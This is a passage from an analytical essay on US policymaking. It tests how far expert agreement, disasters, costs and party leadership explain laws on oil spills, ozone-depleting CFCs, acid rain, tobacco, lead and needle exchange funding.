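She votes yes only when there is both a consensus and a disaster, so in a case like hers it makes no sense to ask which did more. If the disaster also hardens her party's opposition, lowering P to −7, the total drops to 6 and she votes no again.

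Cases that support the claim are easy to find, because someone with relevant expertise usually writes part of any law that follows a disaster. Kingdon's framework has the same weakness, and Signé notes that critics ask whether it is testable or only descriptive. If a researcher decides that a window was open because a law passed, no case can count against the theory. To test the theory, she would have to judge beforehand whether the proposal was workable and affordable and whether the governing party wanted it, and then see whether it passed.

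Disasters that produce no law even when a proposal is ready are evidence against the claim that the timing of legislation depends mainly on events. Of the four spills in the table that came after the 1975 study, only one led to the general law. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Democratic leaders proposed lifting the $75 million limit on damages that the 1990 act had set for offshore drilling. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern 2010) reports that Republicans and some Democrats from oil states opposed the change, whereas in 1990 both parties and the industry had wanted some law. In January 2011 an expert commission appointed by President Obama recommended raising the limit, but Congress did not change it. Legislators had a simple proposal and expert support after a huge spill, but the parties did not agree enough to pass it.

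Laws that pass without a disaster also count against the claim. Congress restricted polygraph tests on the basis of the Office of Technology Assessment's findings. The costly trials required since 1962 had made treatments for rare diseases less attractive to develop, and the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 rewards companies for developing them. A federal task force had recommended incentives in 1979. Patients campaigned for them, and an episode of the television drama *Quincy, M.E.* helped to publicise the issue, so public attention mattered even without a sudden event.

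The part of the claim about text needs the most correction. Experts had worked on both the drug bill and the oil bill for years, but in 1962 the medical profession was divided, and in 1990 Congress rejected the 1975 study's central recommendation. Legislators used the parts of the experts' work that suited the disaster and the coalition they needed. After mass shootings, they often used proposals that had no expert agreement behind them.

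A fair test would begin with every disaster in a field, including forgotten ones, and record before any vote whether specialists agreed on a remedy. It would then compare how often laws passed, and how closely they matched the remedy, after disasters and in years without them. Birkland's work on earthquakes and hurricanes comes closest, but it measures what people discussed at hearings more directly than what Congress enacted.

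## Ozone depletion and acid rain

People usually cite two cases as evidence that expert agreement can become binding law. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1990 Congress ordered American power stations to halve the pollution that causes acid rain. Researchers had studied both problems for more than a decade by then, but had settled less than people tend to assume.

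### Ozone, date by date

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators and spray cans because these gases don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light, and in 1971 a researcher had estimated that losing 1 percent of the layer would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

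| Date | Event | What scientists agreed on | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish | CFCs last for decades and build up in the air | Whether they destroy much ozone |
| August 1977 | Congress amends the Clean Air Act | The proposed chemistry was plausible | How large the loss would be; nobody had measured one |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | Springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent since 1957 | The cause |
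| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses | The cause of the hole, and whether ozone was falling elsewhere |
| March 1988 | Senate consents to the treaty | Chlorine from CFCs was the main cause of the hole | How much ozone had gone over populated regions |
| November 1990 | Congress orders a phase-out | CFCs were also thinning the layer outside Antarctica | How fast it would recover, and how harmful the substitutes were |

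Congress first acted on ozone depletion in 1977, when the National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone but no one had yet measured a loss. A senior DuPont executive had told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". Legislators dealt with the uncertainty by setting a low standard of proof. Their amendment to the Clean Air Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. In 1978 EPA used a different law to ban CFCs in most spray cans. By then American shoppers had cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half, as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a law review article on why the United States embraced the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

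The evidence then seemed to weaken. In 1981 an article in the magazine Regulation reported that new laboratory data might lower the academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss to about 10 percent. By 1984 the academy's own figure had dropped to between 2 and 4 percent. Some American delegates to the international talks said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols in 1978 if they had known what they learned later. EPA had announced in 1980 that it was considering wider limits, but little resulted.

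Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, committing themselves to cooperate on research but setting no limits on CFCs. A Senate committee later credited the discovery of the ozone hole with producing the convention (U.S. Congress, 2002), but the British scientists did not publish their paper until two months after the convention was adopted.

A large assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization followed in 1986 and concluded that continued growth in CFCs would deplete ozone severely. By November the State Department had decided to seek a freeze, then deep cuts, in the new talks. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to urge President Reagan to hold to that position. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to freeze CFC production and then halve it by 1999.

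Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. A research expedition was still flying aircraft through the hole, and scientists were still considering theories that blamed the weather or the solar cycle. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the episode, dates the finding that chlorine chemicals were the primary cause to October. Sunstein lists NASA's Ozone Trends Panel among the influences on the treaty, but the panel reported in March 1988, six months too late to influence the signing.

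The Senate had that expedition's findings when it consented to the treaty on 14 March 1988 by a vote of 83 to 0. The vote followed two minutes of debate, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. EPA could carry out the first cuts under authority Congress had given it in 1977, so no new law was needed until 1990. The Clean Air Act Amendments of that year required a full phase-out of CFCs by 2000, the deadline the treaty's members had agreed on in London in June.

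### Rival explanations of the ozone treaty

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas tested his own thesis on ozone. He interviewed more than 35 people and concluded that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had shaped the timing and strictness of CFC controls. In his account, its members supplied governments and manufacturers with information, persuaded individuals and took over some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their greatest success was with the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, because the choices of those two changed the situation for everyone else.

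The dates from 1986 onwards support Haas. The NASA assessment came months before the American negotiating position, and scientists on his list worked on it. But the British government received the same scientific reports and resisted cuts until after the treaty, even though Britain's own Antarctic scientists had discovered the ozone hole. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, was one of the world's largest CFC producers, and CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. If the experts' agreement was the main cause of policy, it is hard to explain why a government opposed experts it employed.

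Haas's definition of the community also makes his thesis hard to test. A diagram from the Belgian university UCLouvain, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, shows that he included Rowland, Molina and several NASA scientists, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, who ran American ozone diplomacy at the State Department. If the community includes the officials who set the policy, its members almost certainly influenced that policy. It would be more informative to know whether Benedick needed persuading and, if so, how the scientists persuaded him.

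Benedick's testimony suggests that legislators also influenced the diplomats before there was a treaty to consider. Senator John Chafee, a Republican from Rhode Island, had introduced a bill to restrict CFCs at home, and in May 1987 he asked Benedick whether his bills had helped in the negotiations. Benedick said yes. A foreign government that doubted American resolve could see that Congress might act alone and perhaps restrict imports from countries that did not act.

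A second explanation concerns DuPont, which dropped its opposition in 1986 and backed an international freeze. European officials suspected that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would create a market for them. Sunstein thinks commercial advantage and public relations were likely motives, since CFCs were not especially profitable. DuPont also warned that production would move to countries outside the treaty unless nearly everyone joined, which is consistent with a fear of losing customers to unregulated rivals.

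The dates in 1988 limit how much DuPont's commercial interest in a ban can explain. In February, three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused early in March. The Ozone Trends Panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and within three weeks of the refusal DuPont announced that it would stop. A firm with a finished substitute and a plan to profit from a ban would hardly have refused. The reversal looks more like a response to evidence, though it also came after the treaty had made the product's future bleak.

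Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects both the profit explanation and Haas's as too simple, and argues for following the events themselves. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives companies a central role without assuming a conspiracy. Ozone depletion had a mostly technical solution, so the firms that could supply it mattered more than firms do on most environmental questions. Falkner's account seems the most useful for understanding Congress because, whatever DuPont wanted, senators in 1988 were not hearing from a united industry that the treaty would ruin it.

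Sunstein's own explanation is that the treaty was a bargain for the United States. At the time, the EPA estimated the treaty's effects in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Montreal Protocol | United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. EPA projected more than five million deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. The result depends on valuing deaths in the distant future almost as highly as deaths today, which some economists would reject.

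Even so, given these figures, the scientific disputes are nearly irrelevant to the decision. In the model of one vote, fixing the problem is worthwhile on its merits when p × B exceeds C. With B at 3,575 and C at 21, p needs to be above 0.6 percent. If EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, a 6 percent chance that Molina and Rowland were right would still have been enough. Benedick and others argued for acting before full proof because some CFCs last a century. That argument is usually presented as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, but here both supported acting because the possible loss was so large compared with the cost of preventing it.

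The estimates cannot explain the Senate's 80 to 2 vote, however. The White House budget office opposed strong controls and EPA favoured them. Benedick called a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers "a major break" in that fight, but by Sunstein's chronology the dispute peaked after the Senate had voted. The study helped the American position survive inside the executive branch. Senators had settled on theirs without it, though they did know that the aerosol ban had cost little and that skin cancer frightened voters.

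Sunstein also quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who gives most of the credit for the 50 percent cut to a group of activist American officials. They opened with an extreme position, a 95 percent cut, and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. The Europeans wanted only a freeze. Expert agreement made a large cut defensible, but the 50 percent figure was a compromise between the two positions. Scientists supported it afterwards with calculations that it would leave only slight depletion, but within three years the parties had decided that it was too weak.

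### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, turn into acids in the air. It can fall hundreds of miles from the source. An earlier law had made the problem worse by limiting sulphur dioxide only near the ground. American utilities met those limits in the 1970s by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, which kept local air cleaner by sending the gas further away.

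In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to settle the science over ten years. Estimates of its cost run from $537 million to about $600 million, roughly 25 years of the Office of Technology Assessment's budget. It produced 27 detailed reports on subjects from atmospheric chemistry to crops. According to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*, NAPAP's final draft called acid rain a long-term problem that required pollution controls. The draft said that hundreds of lakes and streams would need those controls to recover, but that the damage was smaller than some scientists had claimed. Both supporters and opponents of steep pollution cuts welcomed it, as Sarewitz would have predicted.

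NAPAP published its final integrated assessment in November 1991, a year after the law passed. President George H. W. Bush had proposed acid rain controls in June 1989, and both chambers had passed bills by the end of May 1990. The details of the law were largely fixed while NAPAP was still writing its summary.

Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, conclude that the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) "had no visible effect on the 1990 legislative debates". Schmalensee helped prepare Bush's proposal and took part in the Senate negotiations, so he was well placed to judge. The paper reports two explanations from others, that the programme had pursued good science at the expense of questions legislators were asking and that environmental groups did not support it. A separate evaluation, *Benefit-cost implications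 of acid rain controls*, found that NAPAP's largest gaps were in the cost and benefit estimates that mattered most to the decision.

EPA (1999) gave a different account in its progress report on the resulting programme, writing that Congress acted "with NAPAP's scientific underpinning". EPA ran that programme and had some reason to present it as based on science, but the claim could still be partly true. The research had established that power stations emitted about two thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide, and Congress regulated power stations, although NAPAP did not tell it how much to cut emissions. Such influence would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense, which an observer of the 1990 debates could easily miss.

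According to *Lessons Learned from Acid Deposition*, scientists knew that sulphur emissions had to fall, but the amount, cost and method were unsettled. Kulp, a geochemist and former director of research at NAPAP, wrote while the acid rain bills were pending that they would impose a "crash effort" costing tens of billions of dollars. The Bush administration chose a target of 10 million tons a year below the 1980 level, although no credible estimates of the benefits at different targets existed, according to Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*. Officials picked a point just before costs were expected to climb steeply, and they wanted a cut large enough to win over environmental groups and keep Bush's campaign promise.

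The acid rain programme brought far larger benefits than expected, although lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had predicted. Sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people inhale, and in the 1990s epidemiologists found that these were much more dangerous than previously thought. Later estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and more than 95 percent of the benefits were to human health. Schmalensee and Stavins say that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason. The programme succeeded, but it is an awkward example of matching law to expert findings, because the experts' main concern in 1990 accounted for a small part of what the law achieved.

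### The cap and who paid for it

Earlier air pollution laws specified how cleanly each plant had to burn its fuel or what equipment it had to install. The 1990 law instead capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from the country's power stations at about 9 million tons a year from 2000, with an earlier phase from 1995 for the dirtiest plants. EPA gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Plants could sell allowances they did not need or save them for later, and paid $2,000 for each ton they emitted without one.

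Suppose two power stations each emit 50,000 tons and receive 30,000 allowances. The first can switch to cleaner coal at $150 for each ton it avoids. The second would have to install equipment at $500 a ton. If each cuts 20,000 tons, the total cost is $3 million plus $10 million, or $13 million. If the first cuts 40,000 tons and sells its 20,000 spare allowances to the second, the total cost is $6 million. At a price of $300 an allowance, both companies save money, and total emissions are 60,000 tons either way.

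The same arithmetic made the bill easier to negotiate. If Congress gave the first station 20,000 allowances and the second 40,000, emissions would still be 60,000 tons, and only the distribution of money would change. Senators could therefore fight for their own states' utilities without weakening the limit. They did, and the rules for the second phase grew to about 30 provisions. Another clause then scaled down all the allocations to fit under the cap, which in practice cut them by 9.6 percent. Negotiators expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year, so they had a lot to distribute.

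Costs fell most heavily on a few states in the Midwest and Appalachia that mined and burned high-sulphur coal. Before the law, West Virginia's power stations emitted about 1,030 pounds of sulphur dioxide per resident each year, and New York's emitted 45. Joskow and Schmalensee calculated that the high-sulphur states would have done better under several simpler formulas for allocating emission allowances. These states did not get the national electricity tax they had asked for to spread the cost, but they did get bonus allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers, which let plants keep burning local coal. Congress authorised $250 million for workers who lost their jobs, but by May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million of it.

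### Same science, different leaders

Members of Congress introduced acid rain bills throughout the 1980s, typically for emissions cuts of 6 to 12 million tons, but none became law. Joskow and Schmalensee name three men who obstructed them. Robert Byrd of West Virginia led the Senate Democrats and protected his state's coal. John Dingell of Michigan chaired the House committee responsible for air pollution and blocked any changes to the Clean Air Act because he expected them to tighten limits on car exhaust. President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

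Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989, having promised to be "the Environmental President". The same month, George Mitchell of Maine, whose state received other states' acid rain, replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. Dingell kept his committee chairmanship, but he no longer had allies in the White House or leading the Senate, and he negotiated. The science did not change comparably between 1988 and 1989, so this case comes close to changing the leaders while holding the expert evidence constant.

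Other conditions had been changing for longer. The number of miners in eastern coal mines fell from 202,000 to 115,000 over the 1980s, so fewer voters stood to lose their jobs. The share of Americans who told pollsters that environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, rose from 45 to 80 percent between 1981 and 1989. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, circulated a plan for tradable allowances in 1988. Bush's advisers adopted the idea because it used markets, which suited a Republican president, and because one environmental group's support might deter attacks from the others.

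The act then passed by huge margins.

| Vote | Date in 1990 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senate passes its bill | 3 April | 89 to 11 |
| House passes its bill | 23 May | 401 to 21 |
| House approves the final text | 26 October | 401 to 25 |
| Senate approves the final text | 27 October | 89 to 10 |

In each chamber, 87 percent of Republicans voted for the first version, as did 91 percent of Senate Democrats and 96 percent of House Democrats. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 55* shows that all five Democrats who voted no in April represented West Virginia, Ohio or Illinois, which all produced high-sulphur coal. In the vote model, these senators faced a high C, while party pressure was weak or favoured the bill.

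No member voted on the acid rain programme alone. It was one title of an act that also covered smog, toxic chemicals and the phase-out of CFCs, so the vote totals measure support for the whole package. They also don't show how close the bill came to failing. Byrd proposed generous payments to coal miners who lost their jobs, and Bush threatened to veto any bill that contained them. The Senate rejected the payments by one vote. Democrats backed Byrd by 38 to 16. Two conservative Republicans whose states had no high-sulphur miners voted with him, and a third was talked out of it in the last minute. Joskow and Schmalensee think these Republicans most plausibly hoped to provoke the veto.

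### Europe's treaty and a model that negotiators used

European governments faced a similar problem because sulphur from British and central European chimneys was reaching Scandinavian lakes. They signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in 1979. Like the Vienna Convention, it set no limits, but it supported a shared network that measured pollution and calculated how much each country sent to the others. West Germany resisted binding cuts until 1982, when reports that its forests were dying turned public opinion. In 1985 a group of countries agreed to cut sulphur by 30 percent from 1980 levels, but Britain refused to sign. The target was a round number that enough governments would accept, rather than a figure derived from ecology.

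Unlike its predecessor, the sulphur agreement signed in Oslo in 1994 drew on a computer model called RAINS, built by researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. Given a level of emissions for each country, the model calculated where the sulphur would land and compared the result with critical loads, the amounts that soils and lakes in each area could absorb without lasting harm. It could also work backwards from an environmental target to the cheapest set of national cuts.

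Suppose a lake receives sulphur from two countries. Cutting a ton of emissions costs $200 in the first country and keeps 100 kilograms out of the lake, while cutting a ton in the second costs $100 and keeps out only 20 kilograms. Each kilogram kept out therefore costs $2 in the first country and $5 in the second, so under the model the cut would be made in the first. Under the American cap, a ton counts the same wherever a plant emits it, so companies would make the cut in the second country, where it costs less per ton.

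Negotiators chose a goal of closing 60 percent of the gap between existing deposition and critical loads, and used the model's output as the starting point for each country's ceiling. Some governments then bargained for weaker limits or later dates. RAINS was much cheaper and scientifically cruder than NAPAP, but a delegate could use it during the talks to find out what a proposal would cost her country. NAPAP had produced far more knowledge about lakes, but had no equivalent estimates ready when senators were dividing up allowances. However, RAINS had an easier audience, because its users were officials from environment ministries who had already agreed to make cuts. Reaching that point had taken fifteen years from the first treaty.

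### What both cases had besides agreement

In each case, we can compare decisions made with nearly the same science. American and British officials read the same ozone reports in 1986 and took opposite positions. The Senate had much the same evidence on acid rain under Byrd and Mitchell, but it passed a bill only under Mitchell. So expert agreement was not sufficient in either case. It is harder to judge whether it was necessary. Without a credible theory that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, there would have been no reason to regulate them, but Congress acted on ozone in 1977, when experts agreed much less than they did in 1988.

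Affordability explains much of the action on both problems. A 50 percent cut in CFCs looked cheap next to the harm it might prevent, and the acid rain programme became cheap enough for Bush to sign once utilities could trade emission allowances. Both remedies also set limits in tons of a named gas, which officials could measure at a limited number of factories or power stations. Legislators adjusted those limits to reach a deal.

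Opponents were also easier to isolate than they are on many issues. American CFC makers stopped fighting regulation in 1986. Coal-state legislators kept fighting acid rain controls, but they were a regional minority within both parties, and neither party's leaders made opposition a test of loyalty in 1990. Opposition has since become more partisan. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming chemicals that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers supported the amendment, but all 27 votes against it came from Republicans, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs*. It passed with 69 votes.

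## Tobacco, lead and needle exchange

Congress ordered an end to CFCs 16 years after two chemists first warned about them, but it took 45 years to let a federal agency regulate cigarettes after the government's scientific advisers concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

The length of a lag depends on the starting date. The table uses the date when an official scientific review accepted the claim, except for lead paint, where no such review exists. A statute counts as strong if it restricts the product or practice itself nationwide or, for needle exchange, releases federal money.

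| Claim that experts accepted | Date, and what marks it | First federal statute | First strong federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1964, Surgeon General's committee | 1965, warning on packs (1 year) | 2009, federal authority over tobacco products (45 years) |
| Other people's smoke causes disease | 1986, Surgeon General's report | 1987, no smoking on short flights (1 year) | None for workplaces (40 years so far) |
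| Lead paint does children lasting harm | 1943, a Boston hospital study | 1971, limits in federally supported housing (28 years) | None; an agency banned the paint in 1977 (34 years) |
| Lead from petrol harms the public | 1977, EPA's scientific review | 1970, power to regulate fuel additives (7 years before) | 1990, ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles (13 years) |
| Needle exchanges cut HIV without increasing drug use | 1995, National Academies panel | 2009, end of a funding ban (14 years; Congress restored the ban in 2011) | 2015, money for everything but the needles (20 years) |

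Some of these dates are debatable. In 1957 the Surgeon General said that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and counting from then would add seven years to the tobacco lag. The date for paint is the weakest, because it rests on one study rather than a consensus, and doctors had been describing poisoned children for decades.

### Tobacco: a label in one year, regulation in forty-five

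British and American researchers published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1962 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, set up a committee of ten scientists and let the tobacco industry and other groups veto proposed members. The committee reported on 11 January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It called for "appropriate remedial action" but left others to decide what that should be.

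Within months of the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, proposed requiring a health warning on every cigarette pack and in every advertisement. Congress overrode the rule with the Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The act required packs to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but it barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements until 1969. The tobacco companies accepted a mild warning on packs and in return avoided stricter rules.

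The ban on broadcast advertising involved a similar trade. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission decided that stations running cigarette advertisements must also give time to anti-smoking messages, and smoking began to decline. The companies then told Congress that they would stop advertising on air if they could do so together without breaking antitrust law. President Nixon signed the ban in April 1970, and it took effect the next January. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and consumption per adult rose again for a few years.

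In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration claimed that it already had the power to regulate cigarettes. A bill from Senator John McCain would have settled the question in 1998, but it got only 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The Supreme Court rejected the agency's claim in 2000, by 5 to 4, partly because Congress had passed a series of narrower tobacco laws since 1965 without giving the agency that power.

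Congress gave FDA the authority to regulate tobacco in June 2009, by 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. Scientists had agreed for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, so that consensus cannot explain the timing. By 2009, lawsuits had made the tobacco companies' internal documents public, the share of adults who smoked had halved to about 21 percent, and Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. Philip Morris, the largest company, supported the bill, while its competitors complained that new limits on advertising would protect the market leader.

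### Doubt, access and pre-emption

In January 1954 the tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to fund research on smoking and health. They then spent heavily on science that kept the health risks looking uncertain. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product". Legislators could use this doubt even if it had not persuaded them. A senator from a tobacco state who had already decided to vote no could tell reporters that he was waiting for the research.

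The companies also tried to influence legislators directly. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an analysis of the industry's political activity around the world, describes professional lobbyists, contributions to parties and candidates, and close social ties among executives, lawyers and officials. One legislator later became a lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the American industry's trade association. Much of this contact is informal, so a study of hearings and votes would miss it.

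Internal documents also show that the companies bargained. When the Clinton administration considered funding its health plan with a cigarette tax of $2 a pack, the companies at first opposed any increase and joined a coalition that included the National Association of Manufacturers. *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations* reports that by the summer of 1994 they had accepted a compromise of 45 cents, phased in over five years. The health plan then failed, and neither tax took effect.

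State pre-emption protected tobacco companies from city councils. Victor Crawford, a Maryland state senator who had become a tobacco lobbyist, admitted in 1995 that the industry could not win local fights because its opponents lived there and knew the councillors. The industry therefore asked state legislatures for weak smoking laws that also stopped cities from passing stronger ones. At the end of 2004, 19 states restricted local smoke-free rules in this way, and by the end of 2009, 12 did.

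### What contributions did to votes

The tobacco industry spent $4,359,205 on political contributions in California alone in 2005 and 2006, according to *Environmental Health Organisations against Tobacco*. Researchers have compared such contributions with roll-call votes to try to determine their effect. Luke and Krauss (2004) found that members of Congress who received more tobacco money voted with the industry more often. The political scientist John Wright examined votes from 1980 to 2000 and attributed them mostly to members' ideology and to tobacco farming in their districts.

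A study of another industry shows how hard these estimates are to interpret. *Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021* scored state legislators from −1 to 1 by how closely their votes matched the industry lobby group's position. Each $10,000 a legislator had received before the 2017–2018 session was associated with a score 0.457 points higher. For money from consultants with cannabis clients, the difference was 1.432 points. If the consultants' money caused that difference, about $14,000 of it would turn a complete opponent into a complete supporter, which is hard to believe.

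More likely, donors give to legislators who already agree with them. Suppose that 40 of 100 legislators vote with an industry 80 percent of the time and the other 60 do so 20 percent of the time. The industry gives money to 30 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, and the money changes nobody's vote. The 36 recipients will still vote with the industry 70 percent of the time, and the other 64 will do so 29 percent of the time.

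Counting only contributions made before the votes, as the Colorado researchers did, doesn't remove this problem, because friendly legislators were already friendly before they received the money. Controlling for party helps, but legislators in the same party differ in ways that donors know about and researchers may not. Roll calls can also hide an effect. They miss any bill that a committee chair dropped because of contributions, and if donors concentrated on doubtful members, recipients might look less loyal than other members even if the money had swayed them.

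### Cities went first on smoke-free laws

Minnesota required no-smoking areas in public places in 1975, and Berkeley, California, restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977. The first large studies of lung cancer in the non-smoking wives of smokers appeared in 1981, and the Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke followed in 1986. Legislators had acted because people disliked breathing smoke, well before experts agreed on the harm. In 1990 San Luis Obispo, California, became the first city to ban smoking in all public buildings, including bars.

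Expert agreement probably helped the smoking bans that followed, since flight attendants and restaurant workers could now argue that secondhand smoke was injuring them at work. Even so, the House approved the 1987 ban on smoking on short flights by only 198 to 193. California extended its workplace ban to bars in 1998, and more than half the states now have comprehensive smoke-free laws. Congress has never passed a smoke-free law for workplaces in general.

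In the model of one vote, C is lower for a city councillor because cigarette makers employ few people in most towns, and P is close to zero because many councils are non-partisan. After each smoking ordinance passed, the next council could also see that restaurants nearby had stayed open.

### Lead: what Congress did and what agencies did

In 1904 an Australian eye doctor traced lead poisoning in Brisbane children to the paint on their verandas. A 1921 international labour convention restricted white lead in indoor painting, but the United States did not ratify it. In a 1943 Boston study, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord followed 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning and found that 19 were failing or having other serious trouble at school.

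Experts misjudged leaded petrol for much longer. Refinery workers in New Jersey died in 1924 while making tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men over a few months and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to keep studying the question as more cars used the fuel, but Congress did not fund the research.

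Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive, took over the work, and the industry funded him for about four decades. He argued that lead was a natural part of the body and harmless below a threshold. A legislator who asked the experts in 1940 would have heard broad agreement that leaded petrol was safe, but most of that agreement rested on one laboratory's work, as in the earlier example of ten toxicologists relying on a shared study.

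The geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while working out the Earth's age, challenged this view in 1965. He calculated that Americans had about a hundred times more lead in their bodies than was natural. He and Kehoe both testified to a Senate subcommittee the next year.

| | What Congress did | What agencies did |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 1970: let EPA regulate fuel additives and ordered deep cuts in car exhaust. 1990: banned leaded petrol for road vehicles after 1995 | 1973: EPA required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel and set the first limits on lead. 1985: EPA cut the permitted lead by about 90 percent |
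| Paint | 1971: limited lead paint in federally supported housing. 1992: made sellers and landlords disclose known lead paint | 1977: the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned it for household use, effective 1978 |

In 1970 Congress ordered cuts in car exhaust to reduce smog. Carmakers met the limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so new cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of lead's effects on health. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld EPA's health-based limits on lead in petrol against an industry lawsuit, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Regulators had nearly eliminated leaded petrol for cars by the time Congress banned it.

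Lead is therefore this group's best example of expert influence, but that influence was mostly within agencies. Congress had given the agencies broad powers before scientists agreed, as it had with CFCs in 1977, so regulators could tighten the limits as evidence accumulated without needing a new majority in Congress each time.

### Needle exchange: a ban without an industry behind it

No large industry loses money from needle exchanges. But opponents objected that exchanges condone drug use, and Congress took longer to release funding for them than to deal with leaded petrol.

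In 1988 Congress barred the use of federal health funds for needle exchange until the health secretary found the programmes "safe and effective". The phrase copied the test for approving new drugs, but the government was also refusing to fund research on exchanges, as Des Jarlais (2017) points out in *Harm reduction in the USA*, which made the test hard to pass. Private foundations funded the early studies in Tacoma, Washington, and New Haven, Connecticut. In New Haven, researchers tested returned syringes for HIV antibodies. The share testing positive fell over time, and the researchers concluded that people were sharing needles less.

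People other than social conservatives also opposed needle exchange. In New York the police blocked a pilot the health department proposed in 1985. The city opened a small one in 1988 and closed it the next year. Des Jarlais writes that many Black residents, whose neighbourhoods were suffering from crack cocaine, opposed exchanges, and one critic called the project "genocide".

By the late 1990s, federal advisers and most public health bodies supported needle exchanges. *The discordance between evidence and health policy in the United States* recounts opponents' objections that nobody had run a randomised trial and that early studies in Montreal and Vancouver had not found less HIV among people who used the exchanges. Those objections were reasonable in 1995. But people who use exchanges may inject more often, or in riskier ways, than people who do not, which could explain the early findings,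 and later reviews of many studies favoured the programmes.

On 20 April 1998 the health secretary, Donna Shalala, found that needle exchange programmes met the scientific condition for funding set by the 1988 law. The Clinton administration still released no money, because it expected Congress to block it. Nine days later the House voted 287 to 140 to ban the funding regardless of what any secretary found, though the bill went no further. Des Jarlais concludes that politics, not a lack of evidence, kept the ban in place. He had done much of the research himself and was hardly neutral, but the sequence supports him, since members abandoned the scientific condition once a secretary said it had been met.

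The ban then changed with the House majority. In July 2009 a Democratic House voted 218 to 211 against keeping it, and the spending law that December lifted it. Republicans won the House in 2010, and the spending law of December 2011 restored it. Some later accounts, including *The discordance*, describe the ban as unbroken until 2015, but *Recent key advances in human immunodeficiency virus medicine and implications for China*, published in 2010, reports its removal. No new finding about needle exchange explains why Congress restored the ban two years after lifting it.

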